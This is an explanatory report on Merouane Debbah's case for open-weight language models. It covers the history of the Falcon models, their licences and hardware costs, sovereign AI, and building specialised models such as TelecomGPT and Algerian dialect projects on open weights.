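# Merouane Debbah's case for open-source and open-weight language models

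## Who Debbah is, what Falcon was, and what he has said in public

Merouane Debbah is a telecommunications and artificial intelligence researcher in Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). From 2021 he led the research centre that built Falcon, a family of large language models. These are programs that learn to predict the next words from huge amounts of text, and can then write, translate or answer questions. In 2023 his employer, the government-backed Technology Innovation Institute (TII), put the Falcon models online for anyone to download. OpenAI and Google kept their best models on their own servers, where people could use them but not download them. Supporters of open release expect it to widen access and reduce the dominance of a few large companies. Critics point out that nobody can recall a model once others have copied it. Debbah supports open release, though he has argued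 for it in public less often than his link with Falcon would suggest.

Debbah came to language models from wireless engineering. After a doctorate at the École normale supérieure Paris-Saclay and posts in industry and in Vienna, he taught at Eurecom and became a full professor at the engineering school CentraleSupélec in 2007, according to bepress' *About Mérouane Debbah*. He specialises in random matrix theory, the mathematics of large tables of random numbers, which helps engineers predict how signals mix when many antennas transmit at once. Khalifa University's staff biography, *Merouane Debbah*, puts him "at the heart" of two techniques that mobile networks now rely on: small cells in 4G and massive MIMO, the use of many antennas at one base station, in 5G. In 2014 he joined Huawei in France, where he founded a mathematics laboratory near Paris and later the Lagrange research centre in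 the city.

Debbah told the Convo AI World Podcast in *AI at the Edge* (2025) that he moved to Abu Dhabi in 2021 to build an AI centre at TII as its chief researcher. By 2023 more than 80 people worked there, according to a speaker biography, *Prof. Mérouane Debbah*. He then stepped back from running the centre. The Gas Exporting Countries Forum still introduced him as chief researcher in June 2023 (GECF, 2023), but the participant list in Mozilla's *Introducing the Columbia Convening on Openness and AI* gives his role in February 2024 as TII's senior scientific AI adviser. By then he was also at Khalifa University in Abu Dhabi, where he founded a 6G research centre and now directs the Digital Future Institute. Since early 2024 he has therefore spoken about open models as an adviser or a professor, no longer as head of the laboratory.

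### Weights, and what holding them allows

A language model is a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training starts with roughly random weights and runs text through the model one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step the model predicts the next token, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the correct token slightly more likely. After about a trillion tokens, the weights contain whatever the model has learned. Anyone with the weights and a fairly short program to do the arithmetic can run the model.

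A user who pays for access through a company's interface has no direct access to that list. They send text to the company's servers and get text back. The company chooses which version of the model is used and what it will refuse, and can raise the price or retire the model. Some companies also sell fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset to change what a model does, but they run it on their own machines and set the terms.

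A user who downloads a model's weights can keep private documents on their own computer and run the same version for years. A researcher can measure what individual parts of the network do. A company can fine-tune the model on its own records or compress it to fit a smaller machine. Users can also train away the model's refusals.

Model weights are useful only with hardware that can run them. The largest Falcon has 180 billion weights, which take up 360 gigabytes in a common format that uses two bytes per weight. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues, 2023) suggests running it on eight data-centre processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The smallest Falcon, with 7 billion weights, runs on an ordinary Apple computer.

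An open-weight model is one whose weights can be downloaded. Open-source AI, in the strict sense, also requires that anyone may use, study, modify and share the system, and has the materials to do so. In ordinary software those materials are the source code, but for AI it is less obvious what they are. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024), which Debbah co-signed, divides a model into datasets, code and weights, and subdivides each of those. (A foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks.) The code, for example, includes the programs that clean the data, train the model, test it and run it. A developer can release any of these pieces and hold back the rest. People in the field also disagree on whether openness comes in degrees. The Open Source Initiative, in *OSI participates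 in Columbia Convening on openness and AI*, treats it as binary, so that a system is open only if it meets a set of criteria and is otherwise closed.

Falcon sits somewhere in between. TII published the weights, a long technical paper and a 600-billion-token extract from a web dataset of about 5 trillion tokens. The Falcon paper's list of released items does not include the custom software that trained the models. "Open-weight" is therefore the accurate term, though TII documented its work far better than most of its rivals did. Falcon's makers nonetheless call it "open source", and so did the press. Warner (2023), in *Abu Dhabi's TII makes large language model Falcon open source*, reported that Abu Dhabi had released "the source code", although the weights were what mattered to developers. Debbah also uses the looser term, so when he praises open-source models he usually means models like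 Falcon.

### From Noor to Falcon 180B

The first large model from Debbah's centre was Noor, an Arabic model with 10 billion parameters. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII, 2022) announced it in April 2022 as the largest Arabic language model to date. TII built it with the company LightOn on 128 Nvidia A100 processors, and combined web pages with books, poetry, news and technical writing to get enough good Arabic text. Debbah's 2023 slides also date Noor to April 2022. He later told the Convo AI World Podcast that it came out at the end of 2021, which is probably a slip. *A Holistic Assessment of the Carbon Footprint of Noor* (Lakim, Almazrouei and colleagues, 2022), which Debbah co-wrote, found that running a model, as well as training it, can contribute substantially to its total emissions.

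Open release on a large scale began with Falcon. The team started on its software in August 2022 and on training that December. TII announced a 40-billion-parameter model in the spring of 2023 and opened its weights in late May, under a standard permissive licence. Falcon 180B followed on 6 September, under a more restrictive one. Almazrouei and colleagues give these figures for the three models in the series:

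| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (petaflop-days) | A100 processors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 7 billion | 1.5 trillion | 730 | 384 |
| Falcon-40B | 40 billion | 1 trillion | 2,800 | 384 |
| Falcon-180B | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 43,500 | up to 4,096 |

A petaflop-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a whole day, or about 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. The compute column follows from the first two columns by the common rule of thumb that training takes about six operations per parameter per token. Falcon-180B therefore needed 6 × (180 × 10⁹) × (3.5 × 10¹²), or roughly 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations. That is more than fifteen times the compute used for Falcon-40B, within the same year.

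Both of the larger models reached first place on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking on Hugging Face, the website where most developers share model weights. *Falcon Ascends* reported that Falcon 40B took first place in May 2023 by narrowly beating LLaMA, the model from Facebook's parent company Meta. Falcon 180B led on release in September, but The Decoder, in *Falcon 180B open-source language model outperforms GPT-3.5 and Llama 2* (2023), reported only a narrow lead over Llama 2, Meta's next version. The Technology Innovation Institute (2023) had used four times as much computing power for Falcon 180B as Meta had for Llama 2. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, Falcon 180B scored 70.6 and the biggest Llama 2 scored 68.9, according to the Falcon paper.

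The leaderboard ranked only models that people could download. The Falcon team placed its largest model, Falcon 180B, between the closed models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On one set of programming problems, Falcon 180B solved 35.4% at the first attempt, compared with 67% for GPT-4. Debbah has become sceptical of such rankings. He said on the 2025 podcast that benchmarks test exam-style problems, while people mostly ask a chatbot to make an email sound more professional, and that the field is "a bit lost" on how to grade that. He did not apply this criticism to Falcon, but it applies there too. Falcon did rank first, which brought the UAE a great deal of attention, but the ranking is weaker evidence that people found Falcon more useful than its rivals.

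As of late 2026, the Technology Innovation Institute's Falcon site lists small and specialised models first, including a 7-billion-parameter model for Emirati Arabic, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, and tools for Arabic speech and for reading text in images. The site still lists Falcon 180B as an earlier model in the family.

### What he has said, and what he has only signed

Apart from his social-media posts, Debbah's public record on open models is short. The item with the most promising title is a slide deck, *The Super Power of (Open Source) Large Language Models*. GECF's website gives the file a 2025 upload date, but GECF's report on the event, a workshop on AI in the oil and gas industry, is dated 6 June 2023, about when TII opened Falcon 40B. The slides explain what language models can do, present Noor and Falcon, describe a market with "a limited number of major players", and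 end with a checklist for builders that includes privacy and bias. The words "open source" appear only once in their text, in the title, so any case Debbah made for openness must have been spoken. The talk seems intended to recruit users, since according to GECF he also invited proposals for using Falcon and promised computing power for the best of them.

His other talks from this period focus more on telecommunications. In September 2023 he gave an online lecture on what Falcon could do for wireless networks, Khalifa University's *Wireless Large Language Models* (2023). *TelecomGPT*, a set of slides he showed at the International Telecommunication Union in July 2024, repeats the Falcon paper's claims almost word for word and then turns to a model for the telecom industry.

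The longest record of Debbah speaking in his own words is the podcast of 8 October 2025, which runs nearly forty minutes. He recalls Falcon as "the top-ranked open-source model in the world" and takes pride in what that did for the region, but he does not argue for releasing weights. His main lesson from the Falcon years is that "the value of AI is basically not so much in foundational models" as in putting them to work in particular industries. He also welcomes researchers' growing openness about how they build their systems, but there he is talking about publishing papers.

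Annahar's *From TelecomGPT to sovereign AI* (2025), an interview from 26 December, is more political. It is about sovereign AI, meaning AI that a country or institution controls itself, from the data to the rules of use. In a passage about software agents that carry out tasks for their users, the newspaper paraphrases Debbah as predicting that "closed ecosystems risk losing relevance". This would be his sharpest recorded remark against closed AI, but the wording may not be his. The article's direct quotations concern his telecom model and the future of Arab science.

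Fuller arguments for openness appear in texts that carry his name alongside many others:

- The Falcon paper of 2023 closes with a short defence of sharing models. Its list of contributions puts Debbah under leadership, with Ebtesam Almazrouei and Julien Launay, and names five other people, or rather those two and three more, for the writing. He stood behind the text but did not draft it.
- Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, from October 2023, has him as the 69th of 1,821 signatories, under Khalifa University. The signatories declare that they hold different and sometimes divergent views on how to release open models, so a signature commits him to the general direction and little else.
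- The framework paper by Basdevant and colleagues came out of a meeting of more than 40 specialists that Mozilla and Columbia University held in February 2024. Debbah is one of sixteen authors, this time for TII. The paper deliberately stops short of a definitive list of what a model must release to count as open.

Only the planned topics are known for two other events in 2024. His lecture at the communication-theory workshop IWCIT on 1 May, *Large Language Models: The Falcon case study*, was to cover the "challenges and opportunities" of open-source models. On 6 June he was due to appear at the business school INSEAD in a session called *Open Source AI, Ecosystems & National Adaptation* (2024), alongside Reda Nidhakou, acting head of VentureOne, the commercialisation arm of the government council that houses TII. The INSEAD session was the event on record closest to this report's subject,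 but a search found no recording of it.

### The people who spoke for Falcon

Debbah's colleagues made much of the case that readers may remember as his. When TII opened Falcon 40B, Warner quoted two of them in an article that does not mention Debbah. Faisal Al Bannai, secretary general of the Advanced Technology Research Council, the government body that houses TII, said the institute was "disrupting LLM access". Almazrouei, who directed TII's AI Cross-Center Unit, argued that publishing the weights promotes transparency and accountability.

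By November 2024 Hakim Hacid was the centre's chief researcher. He told The National (2024) that "we have been extremely open" and that anyone could build a business on TII's models. Hacid and TII's chief executive, Najwa Aaraj, also appeared in AI for Good's *Open Source AI*, a session on the risks and opportunities of open models held at a United Nations summit.

In 2024, TII set up the Falcon Foundation, a non-profit to support open-source AI. Khalifa University's biography of Debbah says that his work led to the foundation, but Al Bannai announced it, with $300 million in funding, as Middle East AI News reported in *Could Falcon become the Linux of AI?* I found no statement by Debbah on the foundation's purpose.

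## Wider access and the power of large technology companies

One of Debbah's 2023 slides shows the market for language models as a few "cornerstone platforms" supporting hundreds of startups that sell to end users. It lists five models that the public could not download, from Google's LaMDA with 137 billion parameters to Nvidia and Microsoft's Megatron-Turing with 530 billion.

The slide stops there, but the words "open source" in the talk's title suggest where Debbah was heading. A startup that sends every request to another company's model depends on that company's prices and rules, and the company may later sell a rival product. With so few suppliers, threatening to leave achieves little. Public weights let the startup run a model itself or pay any of several hosting firms to run it. Even a startup that never switches can benefit, because its supplier knows it could leave. Debbah's recorded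 statements do not spell out these later steps, so they are a reconstruction of his argument.

The argument holds only if the released model performs nearly as well as closed ones, its licence permits commercial use, and someone can afford the hardware. Falcon met these conditions to varying degrees.

The Falcon paper's reasons for release have more to do with research than with market power. Almazrouei and colleagues complained that the makers of recent leading models had documented them poorly, "hindering further research and progress in the field", and they hoped that outsiders would improve Falcon. They touched on competition in a chart of training compute, which showed open models trailing closed ones by a steady 18 months or so. The Abu Dhabi Media Office came closer to Debbah's slide in its launch notice, *Technology Innovation Institute launches open source Falcon 40B AI model*, where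 it promised "unprecedented access" to researchers and small firms.

### What Falcon's licences allowed

TII's first terms for Falcon 40B would have replaced one demanding supplier with another. The *TII Falcon LLM License Version 1.0* (2023) required commercial users to apply for permission and pay royalties. *Falcon Ascends* gives the rate as a 10% "authorization fee" for anyone whose Falcon application earned more than $1 million. The licence also treated any model trained on Falcon's outputs as a derivative work, so royalties applied to those models too. These terms did not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source software, which rules out royalties. TII warned in the licence's opening note that the terms differed from other "open source" licences.

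On 31 May 2023, TII dropped the royalties on Falcon 40B and moved the model to Apache 2.0, a standard software licence. In *UAE's Falcon 40B is now Royalty Free* (2023), it attributed the change to "global demand for inclusive access to AI". Apache 2.0 lets anyone use, alter and sell the work, and gives users rights to any patents the licensor holds on it. A startup could therefore build a business on Falcon 40B without asking TII for permission or paying it royalties.

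Falcon 180B came with new restrictions that September. The *Frequently Asked Questions* from the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) explained that companies could put the model in their products, charge for them, and run it on their own or rented machines. They could not offer it to outside customers as a shared online service without a separate licence. Open Future, in *Falcon 180B, open source AI and control over compute*, called such clauses anti-competitive and noted that they targeted a narrow but crucial group, the cloud providers. TII also changed its wording, comparing the licence to "open access" licences in the opening note of the *Falcon 180B TII License Version 1.0* (2023), where the earlier note had "open source". One user in the Hugging Face discussion *Falcon 40B license vs 180B* found the return to restrictive licensing "quite disappointing". Another replied that nothing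 in Apache 2.0 obliged TII to use it again.

Restricting cloud companies probably hurt small users more than big technology firms. In a shared service, many customers use the same machines and each pays only for the text it processes, which is the cheapest way to try a very large model. Without a shared service, a small firm has to rent enough hardware to run a private copy, even if it rarely uses the model.

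TII has kept writing its own licences since. Falcon 2 got one in May 2024, partly based on Apache 2.0, and Falcon 3 got another that December, with an acceptable-use policy. The *Falcon* entry in the OSAI Index, a university-backed catalogue that grades models on openness, covers Falcon-H1, a 34-billion-parameter model from May 2025. The reviewers found downloadable weights and good documentation, but no training code and only a small sample of the data, and they described the licence as "not an open license". Falcon 7B and 40B, both from 2023, therefore remain the most freely licensed models in this history.

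### What release saves and what users still pay for

Even under a licence with no restrictions, a user who wants to run the model needs processors that can hold all its weights in memory at once, at two bytes per weight. The table compares that requirement with the computing power used for training. Its last column divides TII's published compute figures by the top speed of Nvidia's A100 processor, about 0.312 petaflops.

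| Model | Memory for the weights | 80 GB processors needed to hold them | Minimum A100-hours to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 14 GB | 1 | 56,000 |
| Falcon-40B | 80 GB | 2 | 215,000 |
| Falcon-180B | 360 GB | 5 | 3.35 million |

Falcon 40B needs a second processor because its weights would fill the first, leaving no room for the text being processed. TII suggested eight processors rather than five for Falcon 180B for the same reason.

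At an illustrative rental price of $2 per processor-hour, training Falcon 180B, which took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations, would cost at least $6.7 million. The actual cost would be higher, because processors in a large training run work well below their top speed and failed experiments also cost money. Anyone who downloads the finished model avoids these costs, but keeping eight processors running for a year would still cost about $140,000 (8 × 24 × 365 × $2). A ministry or a hospital group could afford that, though a two-person startup with no customers yet probably could not.

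Using an already trained model saves heavy users a smaller share of their total compute. As a rule of thumb, a model needs about two operations per parameter for each token it processes in use, and about six during training. Falcon 180B was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, so a service running it would use as much compute as the training did after processing 10.5 trillion tokens. Most users will never come near that number, but a very popular chatbot could.

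In a paper with Basdevant and other colleagues, Debbah acknowledged that expensive hardware could hold back adoption "even using open approaches". Openness gives an organisation control over how it customises a model, they wrote, but adapting a large model still requires substantial investment in processors. Openness therefore does not necessarily end the concentration of access and influence in well-resourced laboratories. The paper nevertheless lists competition among the benefits that openness can bring.

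Falcon's history fits this concession. TII trained its largest model on Nvidia processors rented from Amazon's cloud business. Its engineers cut costs, partly by using the cheaper 40-gigabyte version of the chip and relatively slow connections between machines. Still, the project promised to loosen the hold of large technology companies while paying two of them for the computing it needed. Public weights weaken companies that sell access to models, but companies that sell chips and computing time can remain as strong as before or become stronger.

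### A state as the supplier

The $300 million Falcon Foundation might have eased the hardware problem by offering free computing time to users who cannot afford the $140,000 for hardware. According to *UAE’s Technology Innovation Institute Launches ‘Falcon Foundation’* (CXO Insight Middle East, 2024), the plan was to share decisions about Falcon among its contributors, help industries customise the models and provide open computing resources for further research.

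The early results were diplomatic agreements. Middle East AI News reported memoranda of understanding on Falcon with the government of Serbia and with São Paulo, Brazil's richest state. It also reported that Falcon still needed, among other things, a marketplace of products and support from major technology vendors. It is unclear how much of the $300 million the foundation has since spent, or on what. The foundation does not seem to have taken over the models, since TII released Falcon-H1 in 2025 under its own name and licence.

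All of this money comes from the Abu Dhabi government, which owns TII. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argued in Project Syndicate in 2024 that the UAE's success in AI rests partly on authoritarian rule. She wrote that the state can direct money and companies toward a national goal, and that firms there have trained models on anonymised hospital records that Western rivals would struggle to obtain. She described TII, Falcon's maker, as a state-funded centre and concluded that a democracy could not copy the approach. Zhang did not discuss whether releasing weights spreads power, but her account supports an objection to Debbah's case. A startup that leaves an American company for Falcon may come to depend on a government instead.

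The part about data fits Falcon poorly, because TII trained it mostly on public web pages. The part about state backing fits well, though the power it gives Abu Dhabi varies from model to model. The Apache 2.0 licence is irrevocable, so the government cannot take back the copies of Falcon 40B that people already hold. With Falcon 180B, it kept some control over who may offer the model as a shared service. Its greatest influence is over future models, because TII alone decides whether to build another Falcon, how large to make it and on what terms others may use it, and a startup that keeps using an old model will fall behind.

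TII's chief executive, Najwa Aaraj, explained the institute's openness in Computer Weekly's *UAE’s TII challenges big tech dominance with open source Falcon AI models*. She said that releasing Falcon openly supports "transparency, collaboration and accessibility", and that its results show advanced AI "is no longer confined to a small number of countries". This is a fair reply to the worry that a few American companies will own everything. It does not address the worry about governments, and Aaraj was candid about the national interest, describing the UAE as "a driver of foundational breakthroughs". Debbah has no recorded reply to that objection.

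### Why few people use Falcon, and how close open models have come

By the end of 2025, Debbah was explaining why the Gulf's models had not caught on. Annahar reported him as saying that Falcon and Jais, another Abu Dhabi model family, lag behind ChatGPT and Gemini more for structural reasons than technical ones. He cited the inertia of existing ecosystems, too few developer tools and a lingering bias toward global brands.

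A survey reported in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives some support to the point about tools. In it, 79% of developers used open models and 71% used closed ones, but the open models reached production 12 percentage points less often. Mozilla attributed the difference to tooling. Of the 1,411 developers asked about obstacles, 27% named infrastructure or computing costs, the most common answer, and only 17% said the models were not good enough.

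Brand bias and inertia explain less of Falcon's position, because other newcomers have overcome them. In August 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek took first place by number of requests on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models, from Google, which had held it for 51 weeks. Eight of the ten models that processed the most text there had open weights, and Chinese developers had built seven of those eight. A simpler explanation is that TII stopped competing at the largest sizes after 2023. Its choice of small models was still defensible, because models with under a billion parameters account for 83% of downloads on Hugging Face among models of known size, according to 华尔街见闻, in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese news report on the platform's summer survey. The same survey found that 1.5% of the models drew 99.2% of downloads, so a few models dominate among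 open releases too.

As a group, open models are now close to closed ones. The leading open models are two to five months behind closed models with similar scores, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), which reports figures from Hugging Face's autumn survey, Reynolds (2026), *State of Open Source on Hugging Face*, published on 30 November. On a set of software engineering tasks, the open models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 both solved 69%, compared with 70% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 74% for the leader. GLM-5.3 cost an average of $3.99 per task, and Fable 5 cost $13.41. In a web-design test, the older GLM-5.2 beat Fable 5 at a list price of $4.40 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Fable 5. These prices are the best evidence for the argument behind Debbah's slide, because they show that startups now have a cheaper alternative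 that is nearly as good for much of their work.

The gap is much wider in science. On a benchmark of scientific computing tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 63%, while most of the open models scored below 10%. Public benchmarks may also make open models look better than they are. The analysis *How far behind are open models* estimated the lag at four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance.

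Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a single index to measure how far open models lagged behind closed ones on 3 December. The best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the closed frontier. The best American open model was 177 days behind and came from Amazon, which rented TII the machines for Falcon. A developer who wants independence from large technology companies may well end up building on a model from one of them, although the supplier can less easily change the terms once the developer has the weights.

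The best open models are also too large for most users' hardware. The largest one that Chinese laboratories released in the first seven months of 2026 had 2.78 trillion parameters. At two bytes each, its weights take up about 5.6 terabytes and need seventy 80-gigabyte processors to hold them, compared with five for Falcon 180B. Compression can cut that severalfold, but most people will still use such a model through a hosting company. If the licence allows shared hosting, several companies can offer the same model, and a customer can switch between them without rebuilding its product.

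## Building local and specialised models on open weights

A ministry or university laboratory has little use for a model that needs seventy processors. The models Debbah now works on are hundreds of times smaller, and someone else has already paid for most of their training. They are made by downloading an open-weight model that handles language well and training it further on material that was scarce in its original training, such as telecom standards or an Arabic dialect. Debbah's own research supports this part of the case for open models, though he has never publicly presented it as an argument for releasing weights.

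Debbah told the Convo AI World Podcast that building Falcon pushed him toward "verticals", his word for uses in particular industries. He also expects AI to move onto phones and base stations, the antenna sites nearest to users, because people will not wait two or three seconds for each reply in a conversation. Phones have little memory and small batteries, so the models must shrink. Mobile operators could then sell AI as a third service alongside calls and data. He does not mention that an operator can run a model on its own base stations only if it holds the weights or has the owner's cooperation.

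### Why translation is not enough

Debbah's fullest argument for local models concerns Arabic. People tell him that they can translate a question into English, put it to ChatGPT and translate the answer back. He grants that this works and that the translation is good, but says the result sounds like "an English guy speaking in Arabic". A report will refer to Mark Twain, and a request for a wedding picture will probably produce a church. Translation changes the words but keeps the references, which come from the model's training text. He concludes that developers must train a model on data from the culture it will serve.

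These are illustrations, and he offers no measurements. Current chatbots also answer in Arabic directly, so few users need to go through English. The imbalance in the training text is still a fair complaint. The trade site AlgeriaTech puts Arabic at less than 0.1% of the text used to train Meta's Llama.

Debbah points out that local text is scarce partly because uploading it requires an internet connection, which is a real expense in many African countries, so people there put less of their language online. Speech is even harder to collect because somebody has to record it first. He thinks India came late to building its own models because, although it had the engineers, too little of its material was digital. Dialects are the hardest case, since there are many of them and each has little data. For dialects, he advises developers to take an existing foundation model and "do the right fine-tuning"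 rather than build a new one.

I think these two arguments are in tension. If a model's culture comes from its training data, a model trained on trillions of tokens of mostly English text will stay largely culturally foreign after a few billion tokens of dialect. Fine-tuning can teach it the dialect and some better references, but it won't replace everything the model learned earlier. Debbah does not address this. His best reply would be that a community with little text has no good alternative, because a model trained on that text alone would be too weak to use.

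### TelecomGPT, step by step

TelecomGPT applies the same method to an industry. Debbah and six co-authors described it in a July 2024 paper, on which he is named last. They started from three foreign open-weight models: Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 billion) from Meta, and Mistral 7B from the French company Mistral. Their processors limited them to models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. They do not explain why they didn't use Falcon-7B, which was small enough and was made by the institute where most of them worked.

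The team first pretrained the model further, on predicting the next token in telecom text. They collected about 1.68 billion tokens, of which 53% came from research papers, about 15% each from code and patents, and 11% from the standards of 3GPP, the body that specifies mobile networks. To find telecom text in a general web dataset, they searched for about 700 keywords, including "beamforming" but not "network", which was too vague.

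This step took about six hours on eight rented Amazon machines with eight processors each. That is about 384 processor-hours, compared with at least 56,000 to train Falcon-7B from scratch. At the illustrative $2 per processor-hour used earlier for Falcon, it would cost less than $800, excluding staff, data preparation and failed attempts.

A model that predicts telecom text well may still be bad at answering questions, so the second step was instruction tuning. The team trained the model on pairs of requests and good responses. The tasks included matching a passage to the 3GPP working group that wrote it, filling in a missing equation, writing code and setting out the steps of a protocol. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated many of these examples and human experts filtered them, so the project relied on OpenAI's closed models as well as open weights. To save memory, the team froze the original weights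 in compressed form and trained a much smaller set of added ones. Instruction tuning took an hour and a half on one machine.

The third step, alignment, used a method called direct preference optimisation. Each training example has one prompt and two answers, a preferred one (y₊) and a rejected one (y₋). Training reduces this quantity:

−log σ( β × [ log( π(y₊) / π₀(y₊) ) − log( π(y₋) / π₀(y₋) ) ] )

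Here π is the probability the model in training gives an answer, and π₀ is the probability the same model gave it before this step. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The quantity falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. The setting β, here 0.1, controls how strongly training holds the model near its starting point. In this project, "alignment" meant only making answers accurate and short, which is how the team defined a preferred answer.

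The best model was Llama 3 with only the second and third steps. The team skipped the first step, further pretraining, partly because of their hardware and partly because they could not tell whether Meta had already trained Llama 3 on the same public documents. They had the weights but no list of the training data, which is a practical drawback of building on a model that is open-weight but not fully open-source. On Llama 2, further pretraining raised the final score on a telecom quiz by 4 points.

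| Test | Llama 3 8B before tuning | Llama 3 8B after tuning | OpenAI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeleQnA, a multiple-choice telecom quiz | 64.8% | 70.6% | 75% (GPT-4) |
| Matching text to a 3GPP working group | 33.4% | 75.3% | 38.9% (GPT-4o) |
| Filling in equations, average score | 40.78 | 49.45 | 49.38 (GPT-4) |
| Equations scoring 90 or more | 2.5% | 9.5% | 3.8% (GPT-4) |

The "before" column shows Meta's own instruction-tuned version, and the 75.3% comes from the model before its alignment step. On the quiz, tuning closed a bit more than half of the gap to GPT-4. The large win in the second row is less impressive than it looks because the team trained on up to 1,000 examples from each working group, while GPT-4o was given none. An operator might want that practised skill, but it is weak evidence of broader telecom knowledge. According to the paper's abstract, TelecomGPT beats GPT-4 "significantly"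 at equations, but the averages differ by 0.07 points, and the real advantage is in the share of nearly perfect answers.

The team scored answers to code and open-ended questions by how many words they shared with a reference answer, which favours the concise style the team had trained into the model. They acknowledged that this is a better measure of relevance than of whether code works. Debbah said on the podcast that his 6G centre has since worked with GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body, on a test built around what the industry needs from a model.

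Other developers seem to have received TelecomGPT's method but not the model. The paper's abstract, list of contributions and conclusion contain no promise to release its weights or datasets. Two months later another research team, in *Tele-LLMs* (2024), found no open-source telecom models in the literature, and released its own models together with every step of the method. Debbah said in 2025 that "we released" TelecomGPT and a later Arabic version, but he may have meant that they were published or given to operators. TelecomGPT is good evidence that open weights let a small team build a specialised model cheaply, but much weaker evidence that those who benefit from open weights will share what they build.

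### Hadretna and Algeria's AI strategy

Debbah has also partnered with the Algerian-French startup Fentech on Hadretna, a language project in Algeria whose name means roughly "our speaking". It covers Darija, the everyday Arabic of some 45 million Algerians, and the Berber language Tamazight. The team trained a first model on 2 billion tokens in Arabic, Latin and Tifinagh script, according to Middle East AI News' *Algerian AI researchers crowdsource local language data*, and asked the public to contribute translations through a website. Debbah said at the launch that the goal was "to create a linguistic link between the different dialects spoken in Algeria", The Maghreb Times reported. He called Hadretna an inclusive tool for the whole population. The ministry responsible for startups supported the project.

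Hadretna's makers planned to open both the data and the models eventually, and expected a second version in early 2025. AlgeriaTech's May 2026 survey of Algerian AI products still gives the figure of 2 billion tokens and mentions neither a second version nor a release.

The same survey describes Hadretna as a foundation model that its makers are pretraining themselves. If so, the project conflicts with the advice Debbah later gave about dialects. Falcon-7B's training data was 750 times as large as Hadretna's 2 billion tokens. By a common rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter, 2 billion tokens are enough to train a new model with around 100 million parameters, a small fraction of TelecomGPT's size. Published accounts do not give Hadretna's size.

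Other developers working on North African dialects have taken the route he recommends. Shang, Abdine and colleagues fine-tuned models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters for Moroccan Darija in *Atlas-Chat*, and found that they followed Darija instructions better. In Algeria, El Batoul Bechiri and Dihia Lanasri built DziriBOT for the mobile operator Mobilis. A small dialect model sorts customers' requests into 69 categories, with 92% accuracy when the customer writes Arabic in Latin letters. Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, helps answer open questions outside these categories. DziriBOT is probably the clearest Algerian example of the approach Debbah recommends, though he had no reported part in it.

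He had a larger part in national policy, presiding over the AI Scientific Council that issued Algeria's AI strategy on 7 December 2024. In AlgeriaTech's summary, the strategy has six pillars: research, talent, infrastructure, investment, data protection and use in particular sectors. None is about open models, although the full text may address openness. In March 2026 the minister for startups, Noureddine Ouadah, announced that the ministry was working with universities and startups on models suited to Algerian culture. As reported, he did not say whether these would start from open weights or whether the state would release them, and he did not credit Debbah with the plan.

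### Sovereign without being open

Debbah's December 2025 interview with Annahar was about sovereign AI. The newspaper paraphrased him as saying that sovereignty is about keeping control of the whole stack, from data and training to deployment and governance, not about isolation. In practice this means training the model on local data, hosting it on national infrastructure, making it auditable, and fitting it to local law and culture.

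Nothing on that list requires anyone to publish weights. A government could train a model, have its own auditors inspect it and never release it, and the model would still meet the definition. Sovereignty means that the owner controls the model, which doesn't require giving outsiders rights to it, as openness does. Open weights support sovereignty when a country wants to use somebody else's model, because it can run and change that model at home. The two goals diverge when the country has to decide whether to share its own model.

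As Annahar describes it, TelecomGPT illustrates the second case. The newspaper says its makers trained it on private telecom data in several languages, including Arabic, so that operators could keep ownership of the intelligence running their networks. But the 2024 paper lists only public documents as training data. The newspaper may be describing a later version, or it may be wrong. If operators did supply private records, they have a good reason to keep the weights private, since language models sometimes repeat passages from their training data.

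The definition also excludes much of what people build on open weights. The 2024 version of TelecomGPT began as a Meta model, trained on text that Meta chose and did not list, so nobody in Abu Dhabi controlled its data and training from end to end. Most governments seem to accept less control than Debbah's definition requires. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, finds that most countries care about being able to run, modify and govern a model at home without depending on a foreign firm's interface or licence. A suitably licensed open-weight model meets that standard, but it can meet Debbah's only if its user also controlled the original training.

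### Who starts from scratch, and whether they should

The best available test of whether countries build on open weights is the CNAS index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Its first version, with data to January 2026, covered 139 projects. Fifty were language-model projects, and 40 of those disclosed their method. Chavez (2026) reported in *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* that 19 of the 40 built on an existing open-weight model, 17 started from scratch and 4 did both. A small majority, 23 of the 40, therefore built at least partly on open weights.

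CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) probably undercounts cheap adaptations. Under its methodology, a model project with a disclosed budget needs at least $250,000 of public money to qualify, and private efforts without state backing do not count. A project as cheap as TelecomGPT could easily fall below that threshold. The index also records what governments have launched, not whether anyone uses the results.

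Sovereign models have generally been more open than TelecomGPT. Of the 50 efforts, 26 had released weights under permissive licences, 11 had released them with restrictions and 6 had promised to release them. Only three were clearly closed, including Oman's Moein, which the government uses internally.

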